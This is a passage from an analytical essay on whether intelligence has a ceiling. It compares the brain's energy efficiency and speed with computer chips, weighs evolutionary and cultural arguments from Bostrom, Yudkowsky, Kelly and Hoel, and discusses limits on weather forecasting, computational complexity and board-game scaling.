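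Carlsmith's figures estimate how much computing would be enough to match the brain, and the minimum could be lower. If someone found a program that did everything a person can do with 10^12 operations a second, the brain would be a thousand times less energy-efficient than the central estimate implies. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* similarly objected that if we ask how much computing it takes to reproduce a brain, and find that the brain does about that much, we still don't know how much of it thinking requires.

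### How much of the gap noise and wiring explain

Allowing for noise, control circuits and wires, Ho and colleagues estimate that the likely limit for conventional chips is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. By their square rule, the limit with 8-bit numbers is about 1.2 × 10^15, or about 24 times the brain's efficiency. These practical constraints therefore account for more than four of the nearly six orders of magnitude between the brain and the Landauer figure.

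The estimate of that factor has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so anything from 5 to 120 would be unsurprising, even before allowing for uncertainty about the brain. The estimate is still close to the 7- to 20-fold gap from Cannell's method, and together they make it plausible that the brain is within one or two orders of magnitude of the best *conventional* machine. However, both calculations assume that moving a bit takes roughly as much energy as it does today, which Byrnes disputes. If engineers learned to run wires at a millivolt, wiring would use much less energy and the gap would widen again.

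### Speed

Most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second, and the upper limit is about 1,000. A modern chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, while signals in metal wires travel at around half the speed of light, which is about 1.5 million times faster.

This doesn't mean that a computer can think a million times faster. A person recognises an object in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only ten to a hundred steps of about ten milliseconds each. The brain gets a lot done in each step because every synapse stores its strength and does its own multiplication, whereas a chip has to fetch the strengths from memory.

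Reading a brain-sized network from memory takes a long time. Two hundred trillion synapses at 5 bits each come to 125 terabytes. A B300 GPU holds 0.288 terabytes and reads about 8 terabytes a second, so about 430 of them could hold the network, and reading through it once would take 36 milliseconds. If every step used every synapse, the machine would think more slowly than a person. But once a chip has fetched a number, it can use that number for many copies of the network. Adding chips can also speed up a single copy, because each chip has less to read, although the chips then spend more time exchanging results. Cannell's conclusion that buying more GPUs gives you more minds but not faster ones is therefore too strong.

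Cannell's explanation of why brains are slow is more favourable to machines. He thinks a low speed suits a small energy budget, since power rises in proportion to speed. He estimates that hardware built like a brain but running 1,000 times as fast would use about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a GPU. A small office building can supply that much power, though no animal could. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost a dollar an hour, and in that hour the machine would do a thousand hours of thinking.

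### Copying and shared experience

A person who spends twenty years becoming a surgeon can pass on the skill only by teaching. A neural network's knowledge is a list of numbers that any machine with the same design can load. Sending the 125 terabytes of a brain-sized network over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second would take under three hours. Conveying as much by speech, at three words a second and about 10 bits per word, would take about a million years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a listener already knows most of what the speaker does, but the gap is still enormous.

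Copies of a network can also learn from each other's experience. When a large network is trained, many copies usually work on different examples at the same time. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, the system averages the changes, and every copy applies the average. Brains can't do this, because no two are wired alike and nobody can read or set their synapses one by one.

Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to optimal, writes in *Brain Efficiency* that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, about 1,000 GPUs could train 1,000 agents that share one brain-sized network. He estimates that the training would take a month or less and cost about $1 million. In a month, the agents would gain 83 years of experience between them. This would not be equivalent to one 83-year life, because some lessons depend on earlier ones, as algebra depends on counting, and all the agents would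 start as beginners at the same time.

For some skills, a machine can surpass people through sheer quantity of practice. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself, according to Carlsmith. This took three days. A person would need more than 1,200 years to play that many games at the rate Cannell assumes for a professional, 4,000 a year. The program probably learned much less from each game than a person would, but it still became stronger than any human player.

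### More than 20 watts

Energy efficiency matters less to someone who can buy more energy. A commenter in the prize thread imagined a machine that matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power. That is 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage in most rich countries. Cannell replied that efficiency would still limit the number of such machines. He put the world's total power production at just under 5 terawatts, which would run only 250 million of them. Efficiency also matters for robots, which have to carry their own power supply.

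Even brain tissue could do more outside a body. The same commenter imagined warehouses of living brains, each far larger than anyone could carry, with chilled coolant in place of warm blood. Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds, which fly efficiently for the food they eat. An airliner burns far more fuel but is much better at getting people from New York to London.

A data centre that supplied its chips with 100 megawatts would use 5 million times the power of a human brain. It could run about 90,000 B300s, with a combined peak of 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals the computation of 400,000 brains, and the chips are only a twelfth as efficient as the brain. If the brain needs 10^17 operations a second, it equals the computation of 4,000 brains. The chips' memory could hold about 200 different brain-sized networks,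 and the data centre could run many copies of each.

The brain could therefore be nearly the best possible use of 20 watts and still be far from the most capable machine, because a data centre can use much more power. An efficient brain is not, by itself, evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. However, these figures don't show how much more intelligent a machine with 400,000 times the computation would be, or whether anyone knows how to use that much computation.

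## Does the absence of a far stronger brain show that intelligence has a ceiling?

The absence of a far stronger brain is weak evidence that intelligence has a ceiling near ours. Even if much stronger minds are possible, extra thinking may not have helped our ancestors have more children, and natural selection works slowly and in small steps. Most of the drawbacks of large brains also don't apply to a data centre. The absence better supports the narrower claim that no brain change with only minor drawbacks would have made our ancestors both cleverer and more successful parents.

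### Three answers to the optimality challenge

Bostrom and colleagues turned the evolutionary argument into a test for drugs and genetic changes that might improve people, building on a 2009 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg. Their *evolutionary optimality challenge* is to explain why we have not already evolved the change if it would be an improvement. They accept three kinds of answer.

*Altered trade-offs* are cases where a change would have harmed our ancestors but would help people now. For example, a drug that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would have been harmful when food was short and slow development was dangerous, but many families can now easily afford the extra calories. The demands on the brain have changed too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small changes might greatly improve mathematical ability and literacy, perhaps by using some of the cortex that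 now handles smells or navigation.

*Evolutionary incapacity* covers improvements that natural selection could not produce, or has not had time to produce. No animal could grow a silicon chip to help its neurons. Selection can also get stuck because every intermediate step has to survive. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but very rare in living things because half a wheel is useless. An engineer can avoid this problem by planning the whole wheel in advance.

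*Value discordance* means we want something other than fitness. Yudkowsky points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The task takes nine single-digit multiplications and some addition, which is very little computation for a brain that may perform 10^15 operations a second. Selection never rewarded long multiplication, so the brain does it badly. A company that builds AI can train it for the abilities the company wants.

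Bostrom and colleagues add a condition that makes the challenge harder to answer. Animals can't grow chips, but this explains why they lack an ability only if neurons could not have provided it in another way. Some advantages of machines clearly meet this condition, because no arrangement of neurons could fire a million times faster, run on a megawatt or copy its memories into another skull. It is less clear whether better reasoning at the brain's own speed meets it.

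They also urge caution wherever nobody understands the trade-off. Stimulants such as modafinil keep people awake, but sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully knows what else people lose without it. In their article for the Association for Psychological Science, Hills and Hertwig ask why we lack a seemingly trivial change to certain brain receptors that would improve memory. Geneticists have made mice with a change of this kind, nicknamed "Doogie" mice, which remembered better but were also more sensitive to pain.

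This is good advice for anyone about to alter a working brain, but it is less relevant to a machine that engineers design separately and can test, switch off and redesign. Bostrom and colleagues say that beating evolution becomes a more reasonable hope as technology advances.

### How slowly a useful gene spreads

Some simple arithmetic shows how much selection can leave undone. Suppose a gene variant raises fitness by 0.1%. Each generation, the ratio of copies of the variant to copies of its rivals grows by 0.1%. For the variant to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies, that ratio has to rise from 1/9,999 to 1, which takes

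ln(9,999) / 0.001 ≈ 9,200 generations

At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, or most of the time our species has existed. Bostrom and colleagues give the same number but describe the variant as recessive, which means only people with two copies benefit. A recessive variant would need about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody has two copies.

Most useful mutations disappear by chance before they can spread through a population. Yudkowsky cites the standard result that a new mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading. At an advantage of 0.1%, about 998 of every 1,000 such mutations are lost.

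Selection can still change a trait quickly by acting on many existing variants at once, and our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size in about two million years. So the arithmetic can't explain why brains didn't become somewhat larger, but it could easily explain why a complicated new design never appeared.

### From neurons to thoughts to children

The first premise of the evolutionary argument is that a far stronger brain would have raised fitness. Yudkowsky separates this into two claims, that a larger brain produces better thinking and that better thinking produces more surviving descendants. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. John von Neumann illustrates how the second can fail, since he helped found computer science and many colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had met, but he had only one child.

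Yudkowsky thinks the growth of our ancestors' brains shows that neither return was falling steeply. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, such as to the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew larger as they became better designed. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on light.

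A small model shows how much this argument can prove. Let a brain of size B do eB units of thinking, where e is the efficiency of its design, and let each unit of size cost c in fitness. Selection then pushes B towards the value that gives the largest

f(eB) − cB

where f is the fitness that thinking brings. The effect of a better design depends on the shape of f. In the table, C is the amount of thinking and b is how much it matters.

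| Fitness from thinking, f(C) | Best brain size | If efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| b√C (gains shrink slowly) | b²e/(4c²) | Size doubles |
| b ln C (every doubling of thinking adds the same fitness) | b/c | Size stays the same |
| b(1 − 1/C) (gains approach a maximum) | √(b/(ec)) | Size falls by 29% |

If better design made our ancestors' brains grow, the returns to thinking must have been better than logarithmic over that range, as in the first row. That would support Yudkowsky against anyone who claims that each small gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware.

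But brains also grow in all three rows if c falls or b rises. Meat, cooking or help from grandmothers could have lowered c by making a large brain easier to sustain, and cleverer rivals could have raised b by making thinking matter more. Even in the last row, a 12-fold rise in b/c would make brains about three and a half times as large with no change in design. Yudkowsky doubts that size alone made the difference. Organs can change size quickly, so he would expect the change to have taken much less time if a chimpanzee-like brain had only needed scaling up. His argument makes some improvement in design likely, but it doesn't show that the improvement caused the growth.

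Yudkowsky also accepts that something may have changed recently. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, so selection has probably not pushed hard for larger brains recently. He suggests that improvements in efficiency may even have begun to make brains need fewer resources instead of making them larger, which would mean that one of the two returns had levelled off. If extra thinking stopped bringing extra children, we can infer nothing about machines from that. The implications for AI are more serious if extra neurons stopped bringing better thinking, although the cause could be slow nerve fibres and crowded wiring. We can't tell from the skulls which of these happened. In the middle row of the table, brain size stays constant while thinking keeps improving.

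### Reading the fossils as a growth curve

Yudkowsky also argues from the fossils that steps up in intelligence did not keep getting much harder. If they had, progress should have slowed, and chimpanzees should have begun to catch up. But getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and a graph of brain size against time looks straight or bends upwards.

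But time doesn't measure how strong selection was. Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains almost certainly intensified, since people compete with their wits far more than scorpions do. That increase could have kept progress steady even as each improvement became harder. He replies that individual mutations must still have given a decent advantage, because otherwise they would not have spread.

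That reply has a gap, which he partly admits. When people compete for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reward, so a mutation that adds very little to anyone's ability to solve problems may spread quickly. This may have happened often if our ancestors' most important competitors were other people, as many theories of human intelligence propose. The point about chimpanzees is also weaker than it looks, because several large-brained human species lived at the same time until fairly recently, and ours may be alone partly because it displaced or absorbed the others.

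The graph is not straight to the end, since skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, already held brains of roughly modern size. Even a perfectly straight graph, as with the logistic curve, would be evidence only against a ceiling very near us, not a distant one. The fossil record therefore gives Yudkowsky good grounds for saying that going from ape to human intelligence was not prohibitively hard, but it provides almost no evidence of how much farther intelligence could rise.

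### "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits, so intelligence presumably has one too, and nobody has shown that this limit is far above human intelligence. He also denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly sees every mind as a mix of different abilities, and he argues that an engineer who improves one has to give up some of another. He expects machines to exceed people in many ways, but he thinks no single machine will do everything better than we do.

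The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops the point about trade-offs in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He begins with David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that any method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. For example, suppose a program sees three symbols, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the fourth. The rule "repeat the last symbol" is right for 0000 but wrong for 0001. If all sixteen possible strings are equally likely, every rule is right half the time.

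The theorem assumes that all possible problems are equally likely, but in the real world they aren't. If symbols in our world repeat nine times out of ten, the same rule is right 90% of the time. A mind could therefore be better than ours at every problem it will ever meet and do worse only in worlds that don't exist. Hoel knows this, so he relies on a broader principle from biology. We can describe an organism that withstands heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas, but no such organism could exist. He thinks a superintelligence is the same kind of fantasy, because specialists would always beat it.

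This is a good argument against a mind that is best at everything, but a much weaker one against a mind that is far better than people at most things that matter. As a reader told Hoel, the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a frontier at which every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but people could be far short of it. The same reader observed that speed also has an upper limit, and machines can be very fast by human standards without approaching it.

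*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel by the blogger Kaura, uses the superorganism argument against them, saying that human civilisation comes fairly close to being one. Tardigrades are tiny animals that can survive disasters that would kill us, but people could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades couldn't do the same to people. Kaura adds that a machine could avoid some trade-offs by switching between methods, whereas a person who would be more creative with a worse memory can't temporarily turn their memory off.

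Hoel partly changed his mind in a later note. He grants that single AI systems now do well across many tasks and expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still considers true superintelligence impossible. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case unconvincing too, and calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

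Kelly is right that nobody has proved the maximum for intelligence lies far above us. But if it could lie anywhere, there is no particular reason to expect it at our level unless selection had pushed us to it. When selection does reach a physical limit, unrelated species often reach the same one. For instance, the light-sensing rod cells of toads and people can both respond to a single photon, the least light any eye could detect. Human intelligence looks different, because one lineage reached it recently and no unrelated species is close.

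### Was it the brain or the culture?

A more subtle sceptical argument is that people have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees mainly because of language. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* offers the hypothesis that only people have an inborn ability to use complex language, and that they are otherwise perhaps one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Language lets each generation start from what the last one knew, which might be enough to explain cities and spacecraft. On this view, a species can gain complex language only once, so AI might produce geniuses but nothing incomprehensibly clever.

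The direct evidence is poor. The post's author mentions Genie, a girl raised in isolation until she was thirteen, who never properly acquired a first language. But she also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of her difficulty came from the lack of language. The hypothesis doesn't depend on such cases, since it requires only that language is a great advantage regardless of a mind's other abilities.

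Yudkowsky considers nearly the same argument and has two main objections. Printing brought large new gains from shared knowledge thousands of years after writing did, so people may be only slightly past the threshold, and minds that could copy skills directly would go much farther. He also doubts that communication explains everything, because chimpanzees with a perfect way to pass on what they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra. He admits that the first step, when knowledge starts to accumulate instead of dying with its owner, could matter more than all the later steps that make it accumulate faster.

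If culture explains most human success, a common argument for a high ceiling becomes much weaker. The argument is that a modest change to an ape's brain led to the Moon landing, so another modest change might lead to something equally dramatic. On the cultural account, individual ability changed less than it appears, and repeating that change might achieve much less.

But the same account weakens the evolutionary argument for a low ceiling. Suppose one person invents a better fish trap and the whole camp copies it. The inventor's children then eat no better than anyone else's. Selection would favour people who learn well from others, and would favour original thinkers less strongly. Kaura makes the related point that people in a group can benefit from being likeable and relying on others' intelligence. The more human success came from culture, the less surprising it is that selection did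 not produce far stronger individual minds.

### Differences between living people

Exceptional people show that the typical brain is not at the limit of what neurons can do. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain can't have been twice the normal size, though his scientific output was far more than twice the average. His brain was also made of the same kinds of cells as everyone else's and used about the same power.

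Brain size explains little of such differences. Pietschnig's review found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, which implies that a person whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average should score about 3.6 points higher on an IQ test. Good nutrition in childhood could raise both brain size and IQ, so the effect of size alone may be smaller. Yudkowsky observes that some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent.

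Genetic studies suggest that many small influences add up. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues compared the DNA of about 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants linked to how long people stay in education. A typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling. Together, the measured variants accounted for 7–10% of the differences in cognitive test scores. Schooling also depends on family, money and temperament, so the variants are not simply genes for intelligence.

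A simplified calculation shows why small genetic influences matter for the ceiling. Suppose 1,000 variants affect ability equally and the helpful version of each makes up half the copies in the population. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so an average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of a possible 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. The highest count among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be about 1,150. Someone with all 2,000 would be 45 standard deviations above the average.

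The effects would surely stop adding up long before reaching 45, but breeders have taken other traits far beyond their original range. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues reported in 2014 that a 2005 breed of meat chicken weighed 4.2 kilograms at eight weeks, while a 1957 strain raised on the same feed weighed 0.9 kilograms. The modern birds are prone to leg and heart problems and would do badly in the wild, so natural selection didn't favor them. Their absence from the forest was therefore not evidence that chickens couldn't grow that large.

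If higher intelligence had greatly increased fitness for a long time, selection should have removed much of this variation. Its persistence suggests that the benefits were small, that they came with drawbacks, or that selection was still removing it.

Bostrom and colleagues favour recent selection and cite two 2005 papers on genes involved in brain development. This support is weak, because in 2007 Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, who had led one of those papers, and his colleagues found no link between the variants favoured by selection and intelligence test scores.

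Ancient DNA gives better evidence. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. They found that genetic variants now associated with higher test scores and longer schooling had become more common. The team warned that researchers measure these traits in modern industrial societies, so nobody knows how the variants affected people in the Bronze Age. Selection has more recently run the other way in Iceland, where Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that variants associated with longer schooling became slightly rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers had fewer children. Neither result fits the idea that human intelligence has settled at its highest possible level.

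### The first species to build a civilisation

Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* argues that human intelligence is close to the minimum that a technological civilisation needs, which is another reason to expect it to be well below the maximum. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from brains like a rat's to brains like a chimpanzee's, and about 5 million more to get to human brains. Farming began only 12,000 years ago. If a slightly less intelligent ancestor had been able to build a civilisation, it would have done so, and its members would be asking this question instead of us.

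Twelve thousand years is about 480 generations. In that time, a gene variant with a 0.1% advantage that started at 10% of all copies would reach only about 15%. Civilisation has been far too brief for us to tell how much farther selection could go.

"Minimum" is probably too strong, however. People with brains of modern size lived for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed. They may have lacked some later change in how the brain worked, or a stable climate, enough neighbours or enough accumulated knowledge. If what they lacked was not intelligence, our ancestors had been above the minimum for a long time, and selection had thousands of generations to raise their intelligence further. That long plateau in brain size is the best evidence in the fossil record for a balance between the benefits and drawbacks of greater intelligence, but it doesn't show that the balance was near the maximum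 for any possible mind.

Yudkowsky draws on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to argue against the idea that the step from ape to human was a fluke that we notice only because it happened. As an analogy, if many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes much longer than five hours, the few who succeed will tend to have spent about an hour on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. If evolution had a few very improbable steps, they should likewise be spread across the Earth's history, so one is unlikely to have occurred in a period as short as the few million years since *Australopithecus*. Selection could therefore probably raise intelligence without extraordinary luck when the conditions were right. This makes the later plateau slightly more puzzling for those who believe in a high ceiling.

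### Which limits do machines inherit?

The table sorts the main limits on brains by whether machines share them.

| Limit on brains | Does it bind machines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from food | No | A data centre can use millions of times more power, if someone pays for it |
| Birth, childhood and the need for childcare | No | Engineers can build a machine at full size and copy what it has learned |
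| Slow nerve signals and noisy ion channels | No | Chips have noise limits of their own, but at far higher speeds |
| Improvement through small inherited changes | Mostly not | Engineers can redesign a whole system at once, though they often build on old designs |
| Selection for descendants, not problem-solving | No | Developers choose the goal, though their tests can reward the wrong things |
| Space for wiring and delays over distance | Partly | Signals travel faster, but large machines still have to wait for them |
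| Heat | Partly | Pumps and chilled water remove more heat than blood can |
| Trade-offs between abilities | Partly | A machine can load different programs, but each one still has weaknesses |
| The speed of light and the energy cost of erasing bits | Yes | These are fundamental limits |
| Problems that no program can solve quickly | Yes | The difficulty is mathematical |

The argument for a low ceiling depends mainly on the rows marked "yes". Physics can't establish a low ceiling, because today's hardware is still far from the fundamental limits and the brain, though efficient, runs on only 20 watts.

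A better argument for a ceiling might come from mathematics. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that the brain's methods may already be close to the best possible for most kinds of thinking. Some puzzles seem to need twice as many steps for every item added. If thinking were mostly like that, a machine with a thousand times our computing power could handle only ten more items, because 2^10 is about 1,000. That would be a practical ceiling for every kind of hardware.

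Nobody has shown that most useful thinking is like this, or that the brain is close to the best possible at it. One commenter on the post argued that mathematics and programming are so new that evolution has had no time to tune the brain for them. If the brain is near-optimal at anything, it should be at old tasks such as seeing, moving and judging other people, rather than at very new ones such as AI research.

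### How much should the missing brain change our minds?

Bayes' rule shows how much weight the evidence can bear. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a ceiling near human level and one far above it. If the ceiling is low, there will certainly be no far stronger brain. If the ceiling is high, there is some chance *q* that none would have evolved anyway. The probability of a low ceiling, once we notice that no such brain exists, is then

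0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

The result depends almost entirely on *q*. The last column does the same calculation for someone who started out at 20%.

| Chance of no far stronger brain under a high ceiling (*q*) | Low ceiling, starting from 50% | Low ceiling, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |

The evolutionary argument is strong only if *q* is small. Even under a high ceiling, a far stronger brain can evolve only if neurons can support it with the resources available to an animal, and if the extra thinking leads to a net gain in descendants. Selection also needs a path of small, useful steps to the new design, and it has to reach that design before a less intelligent species builds a civilisation and asks whether intelligence has a ceiling.

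If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7^4, or 24%. That makes *q* 76% and the probability of a low ceiling 57%. At 50% each, *q* is 94% and the probability of a low ceiling is 52%. For *q* to fall to 10%, each condition must have a more than 97% chance of holding.

The biology doesn't support a figure near 97%. Larger brains were harder to wire and needed more food and longer childhoods, while other people could copy a clever person's inventions without bearing those burdens. Modern genetic studies even find selection against some variants linked to education. These facts fit a *q* nearer to 90% than to 10%, so someone who began undecided should remain close to undecided.

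The best argument for a smaller *q* is that natural selection has had more than 500 million years to work on nervous systems. If greater intelligence had been useful and had few drawbacks, many lineages should have become much cleverer than they are. This argument has some force against modest improvements. A brain that gave every hunter-gatherer von Neumann's ability without any added drawbacks should have spread, so its absence suggests that it was hard to evolve or had some hidden drawback.

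The argument is much weaker against minds far beyond ours, which were probably never a few mutations with small drawbacks away. The same reasoning would also have been wrong six million years ago, before the human line split from the chimpanzee's. Animals had already had hundreds of millions of years to evolve something cleverer than an ape, so anyone reasoning this way would have put the ceiling at about the level of an ape.

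## Does greater intelligence keep bringing greater power?

Minds far more intelligent than ours could be less powerful than their intelligence suggests, because extra thought stops helping at some tasks. For example, better thinking can't replace missing weather measurements, and some puzzles would be too hard for any computer. In board games and mathematics, however, machines kept improving well beyond what most people could follow. Their lead in written persuasion is smaller, and the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of machines in a comparison from October 2025.

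### How far ahead a better mind could forecast

Hartmann uses the weather as his example of an unpredictable system, but he is too pessimistic in saying that nobody can forecast it more than three days ahead. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) put the useful range at about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier. He is right, though, that better forecasters would soon have difficulty predicting further ahead.

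In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a size E. If the error at the start is e, the forecast lasts

t = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

If a forecast's errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Extending it by another 20 days requires measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate again. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that every forecaster faces this problem, however intelligent, and that quantum mechanics limits how precise the measurements can be.

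Added precision helps less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow faster than errors in large storms. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* gives the example of a weather model that works for seven days. If engineers make its grid twice as fine, errors at the new, smaller scale double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. If the pattern continues, the next refinement adds 1.75 days, and no number of refinements can extend the forecast past 14 days. *The real butterfly effect* argues that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz meant this fixed limit, and not just sensitivity to small changes, when he spoke of a butterfly effect. The limit doesn't depend on actual butterflies. *Butterfly effects*, a letter to Physics Today by three researchers, argues that friction between air molecules would stop a butterfly's flap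 from ever causing a tornado.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with the European weather centre's model. They ran ten slightly different forecasts from each of six dates, then repeated them with starting differences a tenth as large. This extended the forecast range by up to five days, compared with the 6.6 days the simple formula would give. They consider starting conditions this accurate nearly perfect, which puts the limit at roughly 15 days. If they are right, the further hundredfold improvement needed to reach a thousandfold would add very little.

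### What AI weather models have changed

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that AI weather models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures with orders of magnitude less computation. An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of records how the atmosphere changes over a few hours or a day, and it makes longer forecasts by repeating that step.

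Researchers estimated that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. They assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely resembled today and copy what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn more general patterns, so the estimate turned out to be a limit only on the matching method.

How far ahead forecasts are useful has changed less. The AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested gave useful forecasts for about nine days. They also didn't reproduce the butterfly effect. After a tiny change to the starting conditions, errors in physics-based models grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but errors in the AI models grew slowly and at a steady rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four other recent AI models also missed the rapid early growth of very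 small errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the training data leave out small, fast events. A model can learn the average effect of thunderclouds on a large storm without making errors about each cloud. As evidence, they compared versions of a model called Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version showed something like the butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Part of this drop could simply be because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each one.

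Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of DeepMind's GraphCast model to make its forecasts fit the weather that followed. Across 732 forecasts for 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

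This result required knowing the later weather, so the adjustments could also have cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small errors that is thought to cause the limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this growth may have little effect on large weather systems, in which case the true limit could be a month or more. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

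### When the number of options explodes

Each item added to the puzzles mentioned earlier doubles the number of steps needed to solve them, so enormous improvements in computing bring only small gains, as with long-range weather forecasts. The writer Ramez Naam used a milder version of this argument against an intelligence explosion. He supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design only a mind about 1.4 times as intelligent as them, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

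The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent mind. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing, although an AI could use more if the next step required it.

Gwern mainly objects that the theorems usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but mathematicians have found the shortest route for a case of that size. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, they found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

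Engineers can also make a problem easier. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way around, its owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Codebreakers can similarly avoid having to guess an encryption key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. If the 100-megawatt data centre described earlier could test one key per operation, it would need about 27 billion years to try them all, or 27 million years with 1,000 times the computing power. Gwern describes how America's National Security Agency instead gets around strong encryption by stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting faulty software.

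In *Complexity no bar to AI*, the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objects that computational complexity is still a good guide to what is difficult, especially if we consider approximate answers to typical cases. That is fair, and good encryption is hard to break in this sense. Gwern's examples show that a hard problem often has an easier substitute, but a substitute may not exist, and if it does, someone still has to find it.

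Gwern also argues that even a small advantage can matter a lot. A runner can win by a hundredth of a second, and a shipping company that saves 1–2% on its routes can undercut rivals whose profits are only a few percent of revenue. Small advantages can also compound. If a company starts level with its rival and each of 100 decisions increases its relative resources by 1%, it ends up 2.7 times as rich. Small advantages matter most when the winner takes most of the reward and rivals can't quickly copy the better method. They matter less in farming, for example, where forecasting the weather 1% more accurately doesn't win a farmer most of the market.

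### Board games and perfect play

Games give the clearest measurements of how strength rises with computation, and some of them have a known maximum. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine can do better than that. Draughts has a much higher maximum. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that it ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how game-playing programs approach such a ceiling. He trained them to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On boards small enough to compare the programs with perfect play, every tenfold increase in computing added about 500 rating points, until the programs played perfectly and the gains stopped. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's computing power leads by 150 points and wins about 70%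 of its games.

Early chess programs seemed to have a ceiling near human level. Around 1982, the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other. Each version searched one half-move further ahead than the last, which took several times as much computation. Searching nine half-moves ahead instead of four raised the rating from about 1,235 to 2,328, but the gain from each additional half-move shrank from 335 points to 120. If the gains had kept shrinking at the same average rate, the rating would have leveled off at about 2,740, close to the world champion's at the time.

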